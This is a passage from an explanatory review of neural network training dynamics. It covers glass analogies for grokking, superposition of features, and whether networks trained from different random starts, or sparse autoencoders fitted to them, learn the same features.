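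During the transition, some units align with the teacher while others stay near zero, just as water droplets and vapour coexist during condensation. Rubin and colleagues call this a mixed phase. They tested the theory on an ensemble of 200 networks, starting with 700 hidden units per network and then increasing the width. In the larger networks, the measured overlaps agreed well with the theory before the transition. In their calculation for modular addition, the error stays nearly constant until the mixed phase begins, then falls by about 30% during that phase. So even their first-order transition can improve the network's answers continuously, which makes the continuous curve on the entropy map weaker evidence against the theory than Zhang and colleagues suggest.

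Barriers for individual units can also vanish from a map of overall accuracy. Suppose a network has 100 units, each of which is either in an old state or a new one. The new state has 99 times the volume of the old one, and a unit can move between them only through a very narrow gap. If test accuracy depends on the number n of units in the new state, the entropy is, up to a constant,

S(n) = ln[100!/(n!(100 − n)!)] + n ln 99

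This rises steadily from n = 0 to n = 99. But every unit has to pass through a narrow gap, and the whole change could take a very long time.

Two weight settings can have the same loss and accuracy and still be far apart. If a memorising region covers accuracies from 0 to 60% and a generalising region covers 40 to 100%, their combined volume shows no dip in the middle, even if a barrier separates them. A dip would be good evidence of a bottleneck, but its absence is much weaker evidence against one. Zhang and colleagues also tried test loss in place of test accuracy and again found no barrier. That adds some support, but test loss also measures the network's outputs rather than its internal structure.

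A hidden barrier could distort the estimate, because the sampler might rarely cross it. Zhang and colleagues ran eight samplers together and stopped when the map no longer changed much. Counting how often each sampler moved between memorising and generalising networks would be a useful further check.

Rubin and colleagues' theory covers only networks with two layers of weights, and it uses an approximation that removes the difference between training and test performance, which is the most visible part of grokking. The theory and the entropy map describe different networks under different conditions, so both could be right.

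### An optimiser that avoids the delay

If memorising networks are far from equilibrium, a training method that favours high-entropy states should avoid producing them. Zhang and colleagues built such a method, called WanD, from a simpler version of their sampler. WanD estimates entropy as a function of training loss alone, so it doesn't use the test questions. The force on the weights is the slope of that entropy estimate multiplied by the gradient of the log loss. Random kicks and friction also act on the weights.

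On the x + y task, WanD and AdamW, the standard optimiser used for comparison, both reached good test accuracy after about 2,000 steps. With WanD, the delay between the rise in training accuracy and the rise in test accuracy nearly disappeared. The weight norm kept growing and ended at about 175, which shows that a network can generalise on this task without small weights.

It is less clear whether WanD works by preventing a glass from forming. It adds noise and also minimises the logarithm of the loss. The gradient of the logarithm is the ordinary gradient divided by the loss, so it can stay large when the loss is tiny. Either change might shorten the delay before generalisation even if the delay has nothing to do with glasses. Zhang and colleagues describe WanD as a proof of concept that is sensitive to its settings and unstable near the point of generalisation.

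The paper also reports that WanD learned x² + y nearly three times as efficiently as AdamW. The experiment mixed the two optimisers in proportions that depended on the current test accuracy. A normal training run couldn't set the mix this way, because the test answers must stay hidden until the end.

### Slow drift without a glass

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, explain the delay without any barrier or disorder. They add a weight decay penalty of (λ/2) Σ wᵢ² to the loss, the same penalty that Kerr Winter and Janssen use, and prove that training has two phases when λ is very small. The weights first follow almost the same path as they would without weight decay, until they reach a connected set of minima. Weight decay then pulls them along this set towards solutions with a smaller norm, and this movement becomes noticeable after a time of about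 1/λ. The training loss barely changes during the second phase, but the solution can become much better.

A model with only two weights can fit its training data long before its weights stop changing. Suppose the training loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², the correct weights are (1, 1), and training starts at (4, 0). The gradient changes both weights equally, so they quickly reach (3, −1), which fits the training example. The distance from a perfect fit halves every 0.35 units of time. Weight decay then shrinks the difference between the weights from 4 toward 0, but with a decay coefficient of λ = 0.001, this difference halves only every 693 units.

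Suppose we test the network on the input (1, −1), where the correct output is 0. The network's answer is w₁ − w₂, which is still close to 4 long after the network fits the training example. If we count answers within 0.1 of 0 as correct, test accuracy jumps from 0 to 100% after about 3,700 units of time. The weights move smoothly along a straight, level valley the whole time, so the jump comes from how we score the answers.

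Boursier and colleagues found the same two phases in a model trained to fill in the missing half of a 20 × 20 table of numbers. Three underlying patterns generated the table, but the model could use up to ten. It fitted the visible numbers almost at once, using more than three patterns. The extra patterns began to fade around time 100, and by time 10,000 the model had recovered the true table. This late change simplified the model's internal structure and made its predictions of the missing numbers more accurate.

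The theorem doesn't directly cover the transformer of Zhang and colleagues. It assumes that the weights would settle without weight decay, which fails when a classifier can separate its training examples perfectly, because its weights can then grow forever. Shrinking weights could still cause the delay in ordinary training, even though WanD reaches a good solution with large weights. The timing is plausible, since with Zhang and colleagues' AdamW settings for x + y, weight decay alone would halve the weights about every 230 steps, and the network generalises after about 2,000. Boursier and colleagues also note that grokking can occur in classification without weight decay, usually later and less sharply. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) and *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) continue the work on small-norm solutions.

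### Is there a sharp transition?

In physics, the usual test for a phase transition is whether the change becomes sharper as the system gets larger, so a steep curve from one network isn't enough to prove that a transition occurred. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to addition modulo p in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They kept the transformer the same, used the prime number p as the system size, and varied the fraction of the p² possible questions in the training set.

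To detect the change, the researchers measured the network's internal structure rather than its test accuracy. They recorded the activations of its last hidden layer on new questions and found the directions in which these varied most. Their measure, m, is the logarithm of the ratio of the variation along the top five directions to the variation along all the others. It is low when activity spreads over many directions and high when a few dominate, as happens after grokking.

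For each prime and training fraction, they trained 50 networks from different random starts and calculated

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²)

where the angle brackets stand for an average over the 50 networks. U is 2/3 if all the networks agree and falls as they become more varied. At a true phase transition, the curves of U for different sizes should cross at about the same training fraction. With 13 primes from 53 to 251, they crossed near 0.39. A finer search with primes up to 397 put the crossing near 0.42, and the crossings lay closer together.

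The largest variation between networks also kept growing with p. A power law fitted this growth better than the levelling-off curve one would expect if the transition stayed smooth at any size. The evidence on the type of transition is mixed. For the two largest primes, U became negative, which hints at a first-order transition. But at such a transition the networks should fall into two groups, one with low m and one with high m, and Bi and colleagues found only one. The primes also differ by less than a factor of ten, a narrow range for this kind of analysis.

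Bi and colleagues think their results fit a phase transition better than a general slowdown. But they measured the networks at the end of training, and each run lasted at most 40,000 steps, so a network that would have grokked at step 100,000 counts as one that didn't grok. If networks near the critical fraction relax extremely slowly, the apparent boundary could depend partly on the length of the runs. A sharp transition and slow relaxation can also occur together, as when water stays liquid below its freezing point.

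### The tests that are still missing

Zhang and colleagues show that a memorising network is far from equilibrium and moves towards it slowly. This is true of a glass, but also of a ball rolling down a long, gentle slope. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure aging, caging or how relaxation time depends on temperature, and they leave a comparison with Kerr Winter and Janssen's measurements to future work. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* did report aging for the same formula, x² + y modulo 67, but its test couldn't distinguish trapped networks from networks sliding down the same smooth valley.

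Changing the noise and the weight decay independently could separate the two explanations. If slow norm reduction causes the delay, halving a small weight decay should roughly double the delay, while a modest change in the noise should matter much less. If the network is a glass with barriers, the delay should depend strongly on the noise, rising much faster than 1/T as the temperature T falls. One could also pause training at different points before grokking, turn off the weight decay and measure how far the weights move under noise of constant strength. This distance would plateau until the network escapes if it is caged, but not if it is drifting along an open valley.

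## Does packing many features into few dimensions freeze in random structure?

In most of the comparisons with glasses so far, the disorder came from the training examples. Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, could create disorder even if the data were perfectly regular. The features' directions can't all be orthogonal, so some must overlap, and a great many arrangements may be about equally good.

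### Too few perpendicular directions

Suppose a layer represents each feature by a direction of length 1. To read how strongly a feature is present, we multiply the layer's activations by that direction, entry by entry, and add up the results. Doing the same with two feature directions gives their overlap, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the overlap isn't zero, each feature affects the reading of the other, which researchers call interference. Perpendicular directions would avoid it, but a space of d dimensions can hold only d of them.

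*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which red, green and blue are three directions in a plane, 120° apart, so every pair has an overlap of −½. Dark red (a third of full red and nothing else) then has the same position in the plane as salmon (full red with two thirds of full green and blue). This ambiguity can't occur if every colour mixes at most two of the three, but that restriction rules out salmon and white. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

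The three directions are frustrated in much the same way as the three spins on a triangle. Any two could be perpendicular, but all three can't be. The best compromise is a regular figure, unique apart from rotations and reflections, so frustration alone doesn't imply disorder. It doesn't imply a glass either. *Frustration without Glass* (2026) describes an abstract network model, not a neural network, in which dense frustration produces a correlated state that isn't glassy.

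### 3,072 features in 1,024 dimensions

With more features, a random arrangement can be nearly as good as the best one. Let n be the number of features and d the number of dimensions, and write all the overlaps in an n × n table. The diagonal entries are 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to n, and at most d of them are nonzero. The sum of all the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the d eigenvalues are equal. That minimum is n²/d. Subtracting the diagonal and dividing by the number of remaining entries gives

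mean squared overlap ≥ (n − d)/(d(n − 1))

This is a form of the Welch bound. Ivanitskiy and colleagues state it for the largest overlap, which can't be smaller than the root mean square. For 3,072 features in 1,024 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.0255. Random directions have a root-mean-square overlap of 1/√1024, or about 0.031, which is only 22% above this bound.

One way to reach the minimum is to take three complete sets of 1,024 perpendicular directions and rotate them relative to one another at random. Each of the two relative rotations has about 524,000 adjustable angles, so this method alone gives more than a million. Turning one set gradually doesn't change the root-mean-square overlap. There are therefore a huge number of arrangements, but by this measure no barriers separate them. They resemble the frustrated triangle's ring of states more than a glass.

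Whether order matters depends on which features are active together. Suppose ten features are active at strength 1 and we read a feature that is absent:

| Arrangement | Root-mean-square overlap | Typical false reading, ten random features | False reading, ten worst features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.031 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Three perpendicular sets, randomly rotated | 0.026 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
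| All overlaps equal in size, if this were possible | 0.026 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

When ten randomly chosen features are present, a threshold of 0.5 easily separates them from absent ones, even in the random arrangement. But if someone chose the ten worst features, an absent feature could look almost fully present. An arrangement with equal overlaps would prevent this.

Theorems by Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a similar picture. They describe when a simple readout, which subtracts a threshold and sets negative results to zero, identifies exactly the active features. If the readout has to work for every possible combination of active features, random directions allow about √(d/ln n) of them at once (11 in the example, ignoring constants), and directions with equal overlaps allow about √d (32). If the active features are random and the readout only has to work with high probability, the number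 can be of order d/ln n, or about 128. This holds for arrangements that are nearly as evenly spread as the three perpendicular sets and have no large overlaps.

### Polygons in small networks

Small networks can find highly ordered arrangements. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to squeeze a list of feature values x into fewer dimensions and recover it by

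x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b contains a bias for each output. Since the ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, a negative overlap does no harm when only one feature is active. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference. If all features matter equally, finding good directions is much like the Thomson problem of how repelling electric charges settle on a sphere.

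In one experiment, a network had two dimensions to represent five features of different importance. When the features were dense, it represented only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

When 400 equally important features shared 30 dimensions, they formed small groups, such as opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Different groups tend to occupy perpendicular spaces, so features in one group don't interfere with those in another.

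Ordered shapes can still involve arbitrary choices. If 60 interchangeable features form 30 opposite pairs, there are about 3 × 10⁴⁰ ways to pair them. The data determine which feature is which, so these pairings are different networks, not relabelled copies of one. Anyone could still read the result from a list of the 30 pairs.

The data can also determine some of these choices. Elhage and colleagues found that features that occur together tend to get perpendicular directions, while features that never occur together tend to get opposite ones. The arrangement is therefore most arbitrary when all features are alike and independent, which is unlikely in real data.

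Even these small networks can get stuck. Elhage and colleagues report that gradient descent has trouble moving from one geometry to another, so they trained each model several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. In a network with five features, they made one feature progressively rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, leaving it out and arranging the other four as two opposite pairs gave a lower loss than arranging all five as a pentagon. Some training runs still ended in the arrangement with the higher loss.

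### The missing step to a hexagon

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) mapped the possible shapes for six features in two dimensions, using data in which exactly one feature is active at a time. They catalogued 18 families of critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero, and found that training lingers at these points before dropping suddenly to a lower loss. In one typical route, the model goes from four feature directions at right angles to five in a pentagon. A positive bias then supplies a constant guess for the sixth feature, which has no direction of its own.

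| Shape | Loss | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Pentagon with a guess for the sixth feature | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

A higher local learning coefficient means that less of weight space lies close to the solution. Chen and colleagues combined the two columns to predict which shape dominates when one samples weights in proportion to how well they explain n examples. Each shape has a cost of about

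nL + λ ln n + c

where L is the loss, λ is the local learning coefficient and c is roughly constant. The shape with the lowest cost dominates. The first two terms alone would put the switch from the plain pentagon to the hexagon at about 445 examples, and the constants move it to about 600. Sampling found the switch between 600 and 700.

Chen and colleagues ran ordinary training on 1,000 examples, enough for the hexagon to dominate, but never observed a step from the pentagon to the hexagon. They note that the step might be very rare. Until it happens, the network stays in the pentagon, whose loss is at least 28% higher than the hexagon's.

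This is good evidence that superposition can trap training, but it isn't evidence of a glass. The network ends in one of a few regular shapes, which we can describe in a few words. This trapping is closer to the metastable plateau in the teacher–student networks, where the weights also stay in a simple state although a better one exists.

### When only the statistics matter

In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) studied much larger versions of the toy model, with up to 8,192 interchangeable features and separate matrices for compressing and recovering them. The product of the two matrices shows how strongly each input affects each output. In a trained network with 512 features, each active 4.5% of the time, every feature affected its own output with a strength of 1.29 ± 0.01, and the biases were all close to −0.18. The product's other entries, which cause the interference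 between features, looked like random noise.

As the networks grew, the total interference at each output came closer to a normal distribution, as expected for a sum of many small contributions. The loss then depends on only three numbers: how strongly features affect their own outputs, the bias, and the overall size of the interference. Individual interference terms can change without affecting the loss as long as these three numbers stay the same.

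Cowsik and colleagues tested this by building a network by hand. Its weights formed a regular pattern resembling a Persian rug, and its loss matched that of the trained networks. A random-looking arrangement and an ordered one can therefore perform equally well. This supports the first step of the glass claim, that many solutions have nearly equal loss, but Cowsik and colleagues didn't test whether training gets stuck among them.

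These networks differ from those of Elhage and colleagues in size, the ratio of features to dimensions, and having separate matrices, so it isn't clear which difference explains the loss of regular shapes.

### A denoising experiment

A preliminary experiment from January 2026 looked for frustration in the individual weights. The network is trained to remove a little random noise from a list of zeros with two or three ones. It has one hidden layer with the activation function tanh³ and no biases. In the case with superposition, it has 3,072 inputs, which act as the features, and 1,024 hidden units. The author adjusted the loss because nearly all correct outputs are zero, so plain squared error would reward a network for always outputting zero.

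The network trained on effectively unlimited data in which all features were equivalent. The quenched disorder therefore could not come from a fixed training set, and any irregularity in the final weights had to arise during training.

A comparison network with the same number of weights had more hidden units than features, so it didn't need superposition. After training, each of its hidden units handled at most one feature, and its weights took only five distinct values, apart from small numerical errors. In the network with superposition, the weights also formed clusters, but the values within each cluster were scattered and looked random.

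The author explains the scatter in two stages:

1. Early in training, each weight from an input to a hidden unit settles near zero or near one of two values, about +1.5 and −1.5. This creates a coarse pattern of zeros, pluses and minuses.
2. Every weight then moves to the exact value that minimises the loss, given that pattern. Some features happen to share hidden units with more features than others do, so their weights settle at slightly different values.

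The coarse pattern acts as quenched disorder (randomness that stays fixed) for the finer adjustments, even though it arose in the same network. It may therefore become fixed early.

According to the author's simplified theory, almost any random pattern of weights is close to optimal if the right fraction of them is nonzero. The signs of the weights add less disorder than one might expect, because all the nonzero weights into a given hidden unit have the same sign. Reversing the sign of every weight into and out of that unit also leaves the output unchanged, since tanh³ is an odd function. Solutions therefore differ mainly in which features each unit responds to.

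Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of these weights are nonzero. Each hidden unit then responds to about 31 features, and each feature uses about 10 units. Recording which of the 3.1 million weights are nonzero takes about 254,000 bits. The order of the hidden units accounts for only about 8,800 of those bits, so an enormous number of patterns would remain even if we counted those that differ only in that order as one.

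The theory predicts that the scatter within each cluster approaches a normal distribution in very large networks. The measured clusters only partly match this prediction. The central one looks roughly normal, though uneven, while the outer ones have further structure and may each contain two kinds of weight. The author suggests that the theory misses some subtle regularity and that the network may be too small for the prediction to hold well. The author also expects some patterns to be slightly better than others, a difference the theory ignores.

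Whether superposition produces a random pattern also depends on the choice of network, even among closely related ones. The author picked the unusual activation function and loss partly because they make the theory easier. With more standard choices, the weights formed clusters that depended on one another, and the simple theory no longer applied. With 768 features and 512 hidden units, these more standard choices produced a regular structure in the weights that the author couldn't explain.

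The experiment also provides little evidence about trapping. A pattern that forms early might persist because barriers hold it in place, or because the alternatives are no better. One could test this by switching a few connections in a trained network and continuing the training with noise. If barriers hold the pattern in place, rearrangements should become much rarer as the noise gets weaker; otherwise, the pattern should drift.

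### Does the disorder hide the features?

A random pattern has no short description. If a unit responds to 31 unrelated features, someone inspecting it can only list them. On this view, disorder makes a network harder to inspect because a complete description of its weights is nearly as long as a list of them.

The write-up of the denoising experiment takes a more hopeful view. In physics, irreducible noise often makes large-scale behaviour less dependent on small details, so the two can be studied separately. For example, an engineer can calculate how well a semiconductor conducts without knowing the position of every impurity. If the same holds for networks, a researcher could describe the large-scale structure exactly and treat the rest as noise of a known strength.

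Cowsik and colleagues, for example, can predict the loss of networks with millions of irregular weights from three numbers and a simple rule. But the loss is an average over inputs. We still need the individual overlaps to predict which absent feature will appear to be present on a particular input.

Treating the interference as noise can hide rare failures. In the example with 1,024 dimensions, it would make the false reading of 0.94 from the ten worst features seem practically impossible. Elhage and colleagues found a similar weakness in their toy models, whose vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen input changes more than tripled as superposition formed. They hesitate to conclude that superposition explains this kind of vulnerability in practice.

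Neither view implies that the features are disordered. In the toy models, every feature has a clear meaning because the researchers chose the features in advance. Only the arrangement of their directions is arbitrary. With a labelled list of the 3,072 directions, we could read the network's activations quite accurately without knowing why those directions arose. We have no such list for a real network, so the difficulty is finding the directions.

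### From toy models to real networks

Ivanitskiy and colleagues summarise some of the evidence for superposition in language models. In one set of word embeddings, which represent words as directions, "tie" combines several more basic directions, including one close to words for clothing and another close to words for competition records. Researchers have also found understandable features in the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These results suggest that real networks use superposition, but they don't establish whether the features are arranged randomly or in an ordered way.

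Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks, and that the regular shapes may be partly specific to their toy model. Real features differ in importance and often occur together. When a toy model had to represent two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, the features within each set became nearly perpendicular, even though the two sets shared the same space. If language models behave similarly, the most arbitrary overlaps may be between features that rarely occur together, where interference does the least harm.

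Some real features may also need more than one direction. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite recent work that found features with a more complicated geometry. A table of overlaps between single directions would be incomplete for these features. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proposes classifying the geometry and interference of features in ways that don't depend on the choice of coordinates, which would make networks easier to compare.

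One test would be to train two language models on the same data from different random starts, match their features by meaning and compare how much each pair of features overlaps in the two models. Rotating a whole layer doesn't change the overlaps, so it wouldn't affect the comparison. The same pairs should have large overlaps in both models if the data determine the arrangement, but if the arrangement is random, a pair's overlap in one model should barely predict its overlap in the other. The test depends on identifying the features reliably, which is difficult because even two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can find different features.

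## Do networks trained from different starts learn the same features?

Two networks that differ only in their random starting weights can look similar or different, depending on what researchers compare. They have compared single neurons, the subspaces that groups of neurons span, the dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders, circuits (connected units that carry out a computation together), and the relations between inputs, such as which pictures a network treats as similar.

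Suppose two networks both represent two independent properties of a text, whether it is French and whether it is formal. The first network has one neuron for each property. In the second, one neuron responds to the sum of the two properties and the other to their difference. No neuron in one network has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in the other. If 100 properties were mixed evenly, the best correlation would be 0.1. Yet a fixed linear formula converts the activations of one network exactly into those of the other, so the two sets of neurons span the same subspace and carry the same information.

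### Matching neurons

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (*Convergent Learning*, 2015) trained four copies of an image classifier on ImageNet from different random weights. The four reached nearly the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues recorded how strongly each unit responded to the validation images and looked for the unit in another network whose responses were most correlated with it. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of the units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. The share was 37%, 63%, 92% and 75% in the next four layers.

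Units near the input repeat across training runs much more often than deeper units. This only weakly supports Yoshino's calculation, which predicts that solutions differ most in the middle layers, because early layers of image classifiers usually detect simple things such as edges, which would be useful in almost any training run.

Some units with no single counterpart might match a mixture of units in the other network, as in the example with French and formal texts. To check, Li and colleagues predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. Predicting a unit took an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second, so small groups of units seem to span similar subspaces in those layers of the two networks. Predictions were poor in the three later layers, even without the penalty. They couldn't tell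 whether those layers really differ between networks or the fitting method failed.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran a similar test on five versions of GPT-2, trained on the same data from different random starts. They correlated the neurons' activations across models on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron, they took its highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other models, averaged these and subtracted a baseline. To get the baseline, they randomly rotated the other models' neurons, which shows how high a correlation to expect if individual neurons have no special status.

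Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if it scored more than 0.5 above the baseline. In GPT2-medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) did. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.16% in GPT2-small. They acknowledge that the cut-off is arbitrary, but a neuron with a good counterpart in one model usually had an almost equally good one in all the others.

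The universal neurons were also unusually easy to interpret. Some respond to a particular letter, others to a comma just before the current token or to medical text. They are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of a neuron that represents a single feature. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through training in five GPT-2 models. They appeared early, over 80% were still universal at later checkpoints, and switching them off raised the loss significantly.

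Two language models could hold identical features and still have few matching neurons, if they spread each feature over many neurons. A low rate of matching neurons therefore doesn't show that about 97% of a model's features are peculiar to one training run. In the teacher–student networks of Barbier and colleagues, two ideal students should have matching units once they have specialised, but those networks have no superposition. Testing whether language models learn the same features requires a method that finds features without assuming that they line up with neurons.

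### When the instrument gives a different answer each time

A sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of directions, is such a method. But it is itself a neural network that starts from random weights, so training it more than once may produce different solutions.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much this matters. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 dictionary entries, on the activations of one layer of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Each entry has two directions, one for detecting the feature and one for writing it back into the activations. Paulo and Belrose paired the entries one to one by cosine similarity, once for each direction, much as Ainsworth and colleagues paired units. They counted an entry as shared if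 it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Only 42% of the entries were shared. For an autoencoder with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, 30% were shared. Among nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched entries had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

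The language model stayed the same, so it can't have caused any of this variation. The result shows that a comparison of two models through one autoencoder each would be hard to interpret. If the two dictionaries shared 42% of their entries, that would be at least as much agreement as Paulo and Belrose found within a single model. The experiment didn't test whether two separately trained models have different features.

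### Two dictionaries for one plane

Different dictionaries may express the same representation in different coordinates. For example, suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle in some plane. One autoencoder could cover that plane with three directions 120° apart, and another could use those directions rotated by 60° within the plane. Every direction in one set would then have a cosine similarity of at most 0.5 with any in the other, so none would count as shared, although both sets span the same plane.

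In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence that this happens in practice. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated, for each entry, the probability that a similar one appears in another run. About 52% of the entries reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. The entries look more stable than in Paulo and Belrose's results, but the matching criterion was looser because it compared only one of an entry's two directions and allowed several entries to share a counterpart.

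The unstable entries mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for the stable ones, and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them made little difference to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity. As a group, the unstable entries in one run spanned nearly the same subspace as those in another.

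They also tested the explanation on artificial data with known features. Eighty features had independent directions in a space of 32 dimensions, and another 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but entries for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding into a plane is enough to make features unstable, but not that it accounts for every unstable entry in a real model.

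### Can the method be made more reliable?

Several groups have argued that instability is a fixable fault. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a consistency of 0.80 on a language model's activations, using TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k most active entries for each input. This consistency is the average cosine similarity between paired features, not the share of features that match, so it doesn't directly contradict the 42%. The average would also be 0.80 if 60% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest about 0.53.

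Song and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for optimism. If every input really is a combination of at most k features, and no two such combinations give the same activations, then a rich enough data set determines the dictionary completely, apart from the order and scale of its entries. In a test with 16 artificial features in 8 dimensions, TopK autoencoders recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.97, against 0.63 for the standard type. The guarantee is far out of reach for a language model, however. With F entries, it uses a data set of

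k × (number of ways to choose k entries from F)²

specially chosen inputs. For 16,384 entries with 64 active at a time, that is more than 10³⁶⁰. Recovery may succeed with much less data, as it did in the small test, but then the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Researchers also disagree about which type of autoencoder is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found TopK autoencoders less stable than the standard type, which uses a penalty to keep most entries inactive, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. Like Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues found the standard type more stable. Fewer than 1% of its entries were unstable in their tests, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. One suggested explanation for the disagreement is that the experiments differed in how many entries never became active.

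Archetypal autoencoders seemed to be a more direct remedy. They restrict every dictionary direction to a weighted average of real activations, which keeps the dictionary close to the data (*Archetypal SAE*, 2025). In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung traced the reported stability across runs to the fact that every run had started with the same dictionary. When they used different random starting dictionaries on Pythia-160M, the average distance between archetypal dictionaries fell to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, while the distance between ordinary TopK dictionaries fell to about 0.17, so the restriction slowed convergence in this test.

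Gerasimov and colleagues had more success by pooling the dictionaries of several runs, removing duplicates and starting a new autoencoder from the entries that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new autoencoder reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable entries. With longer training alone, about 8% of the entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

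Reproducibility is also a useful check on interpretations. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, automatic tools still produced convincing descriptions of many entries, but few of those entries reappeared in other runs.

A fair comparison of two separately trained language models would require training several autoencoders on each and comparing the agreement between models with the agreement within each model. Directions in two models aren't directly comparable, so researchers would have to match the autoencoders' entries by when they are active on the same text. Gerasimov and colleagues cite *Towards Universality* (2025), in which Junxuan Wang and colleagues identified corresponding features in language models with different architectures. Such matches show that some features recur across models. An unmatched feature is much weaker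 evidence that the models differ, unless it reappears reliably in autoencoders trained on the same model.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition avoids the measuring problem because researchers can work out the complete circuit. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues did this for a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, a kind of task also used to study grokking.

The circuit places each number on a circle. With modulus p and a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a sits at the angle θa, where θ = 2πk/p. The network holds the cosine and sine of this angle, and it combines them for two numbers a and b through the identity

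cos θ(a + b) = cos θa · cos θb − sin θa · sin θb

along with the matching identity for the sine. It then gives every possible answer c the score cos θ(a + b − c), which is highest, at 1, when c is correct. This resembles adding hours on a clock face.

One frequency gives a narrow win, because the neighbouring answers score almost as much. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies. With modulus 11, for example, the totals are:

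| Frequencies | Correct answer | Off by 1 | Off by 2 | Off by 3 | Off by 4 | Off by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0.84 | 0.42 | −0.14 | −0.65 | −0.96 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.70 | −0.54 | 0.27 | 0.19 | −1.61 |
| 2 and 5 | 2 | −0.54 | 0.19 | −1.61 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1.26 | −0.24 | −1.10 | −0.80 | −0.12 |

The pairs (1, 3) and (2, 5) give the same totals in a different order, so the correct answer wins by 1.30 with either pair. Five of the ten possible pairs give this margin, and the other five give a smaller one of 0.74. The five better pairs suit the task equally well, so the starting weights and the selection of training examples can determine which one the network learns. The network of Nanda and colleagues used five of its 56 available frequencies, and there are about 3.8 million ways to choose five.

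Networks that use different frequencies differ in more than how their neurons are labelled. A neuron that follows a cosine of frequency 1 has zero correlation, over all the inputs, with one that follows a cosine of frequency 2. If one network uses frequencies 1 and 3 and another uses 2 and 5, a search for matching neurons would find none. Someone who understood the first network could still understand the second in about a minute, because only the two frequencies have changed.

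### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Networks can also differ in more than their frequencies. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that some networks use a second method, which they named the pizza algorithm. It adds the positions of a and b on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint between the two positions lies at the angle θ(a + b)/2 or directly opposite, and its distance from the centre is

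r = |cos(θ(a − b)/2)|

The network has to double this angle to get θ(a + b), which it can do approximately with absolute values. For a point (x, y) at angle φ and distance r from the centre, |x| − |y| equals r cos 2φ divided by a number between 1 and 1.41. Doubling also removes the ambiguity between the two opposite positions.

Both methods give correct answers, but one can tell them apart by checking whether the score depends on the difference a − b. In the clock method it doesn't. In the pizza method the score weakens when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, and other frequencies have to make up for the weak one.

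Bilal Chughtai and colleagues (2023) studied a wider class of tasks, in which a network combines two elements of a mathematical group, such as two reorderings of five objects. In these tasks, matrices replace the angles. The researchers could describe the whole family of circuits that the networks learn, but each network used an arbitrary selection from that family and learned them in an arbitrary order. Gurnee and colleagues list this work as mixed evidence for universality.

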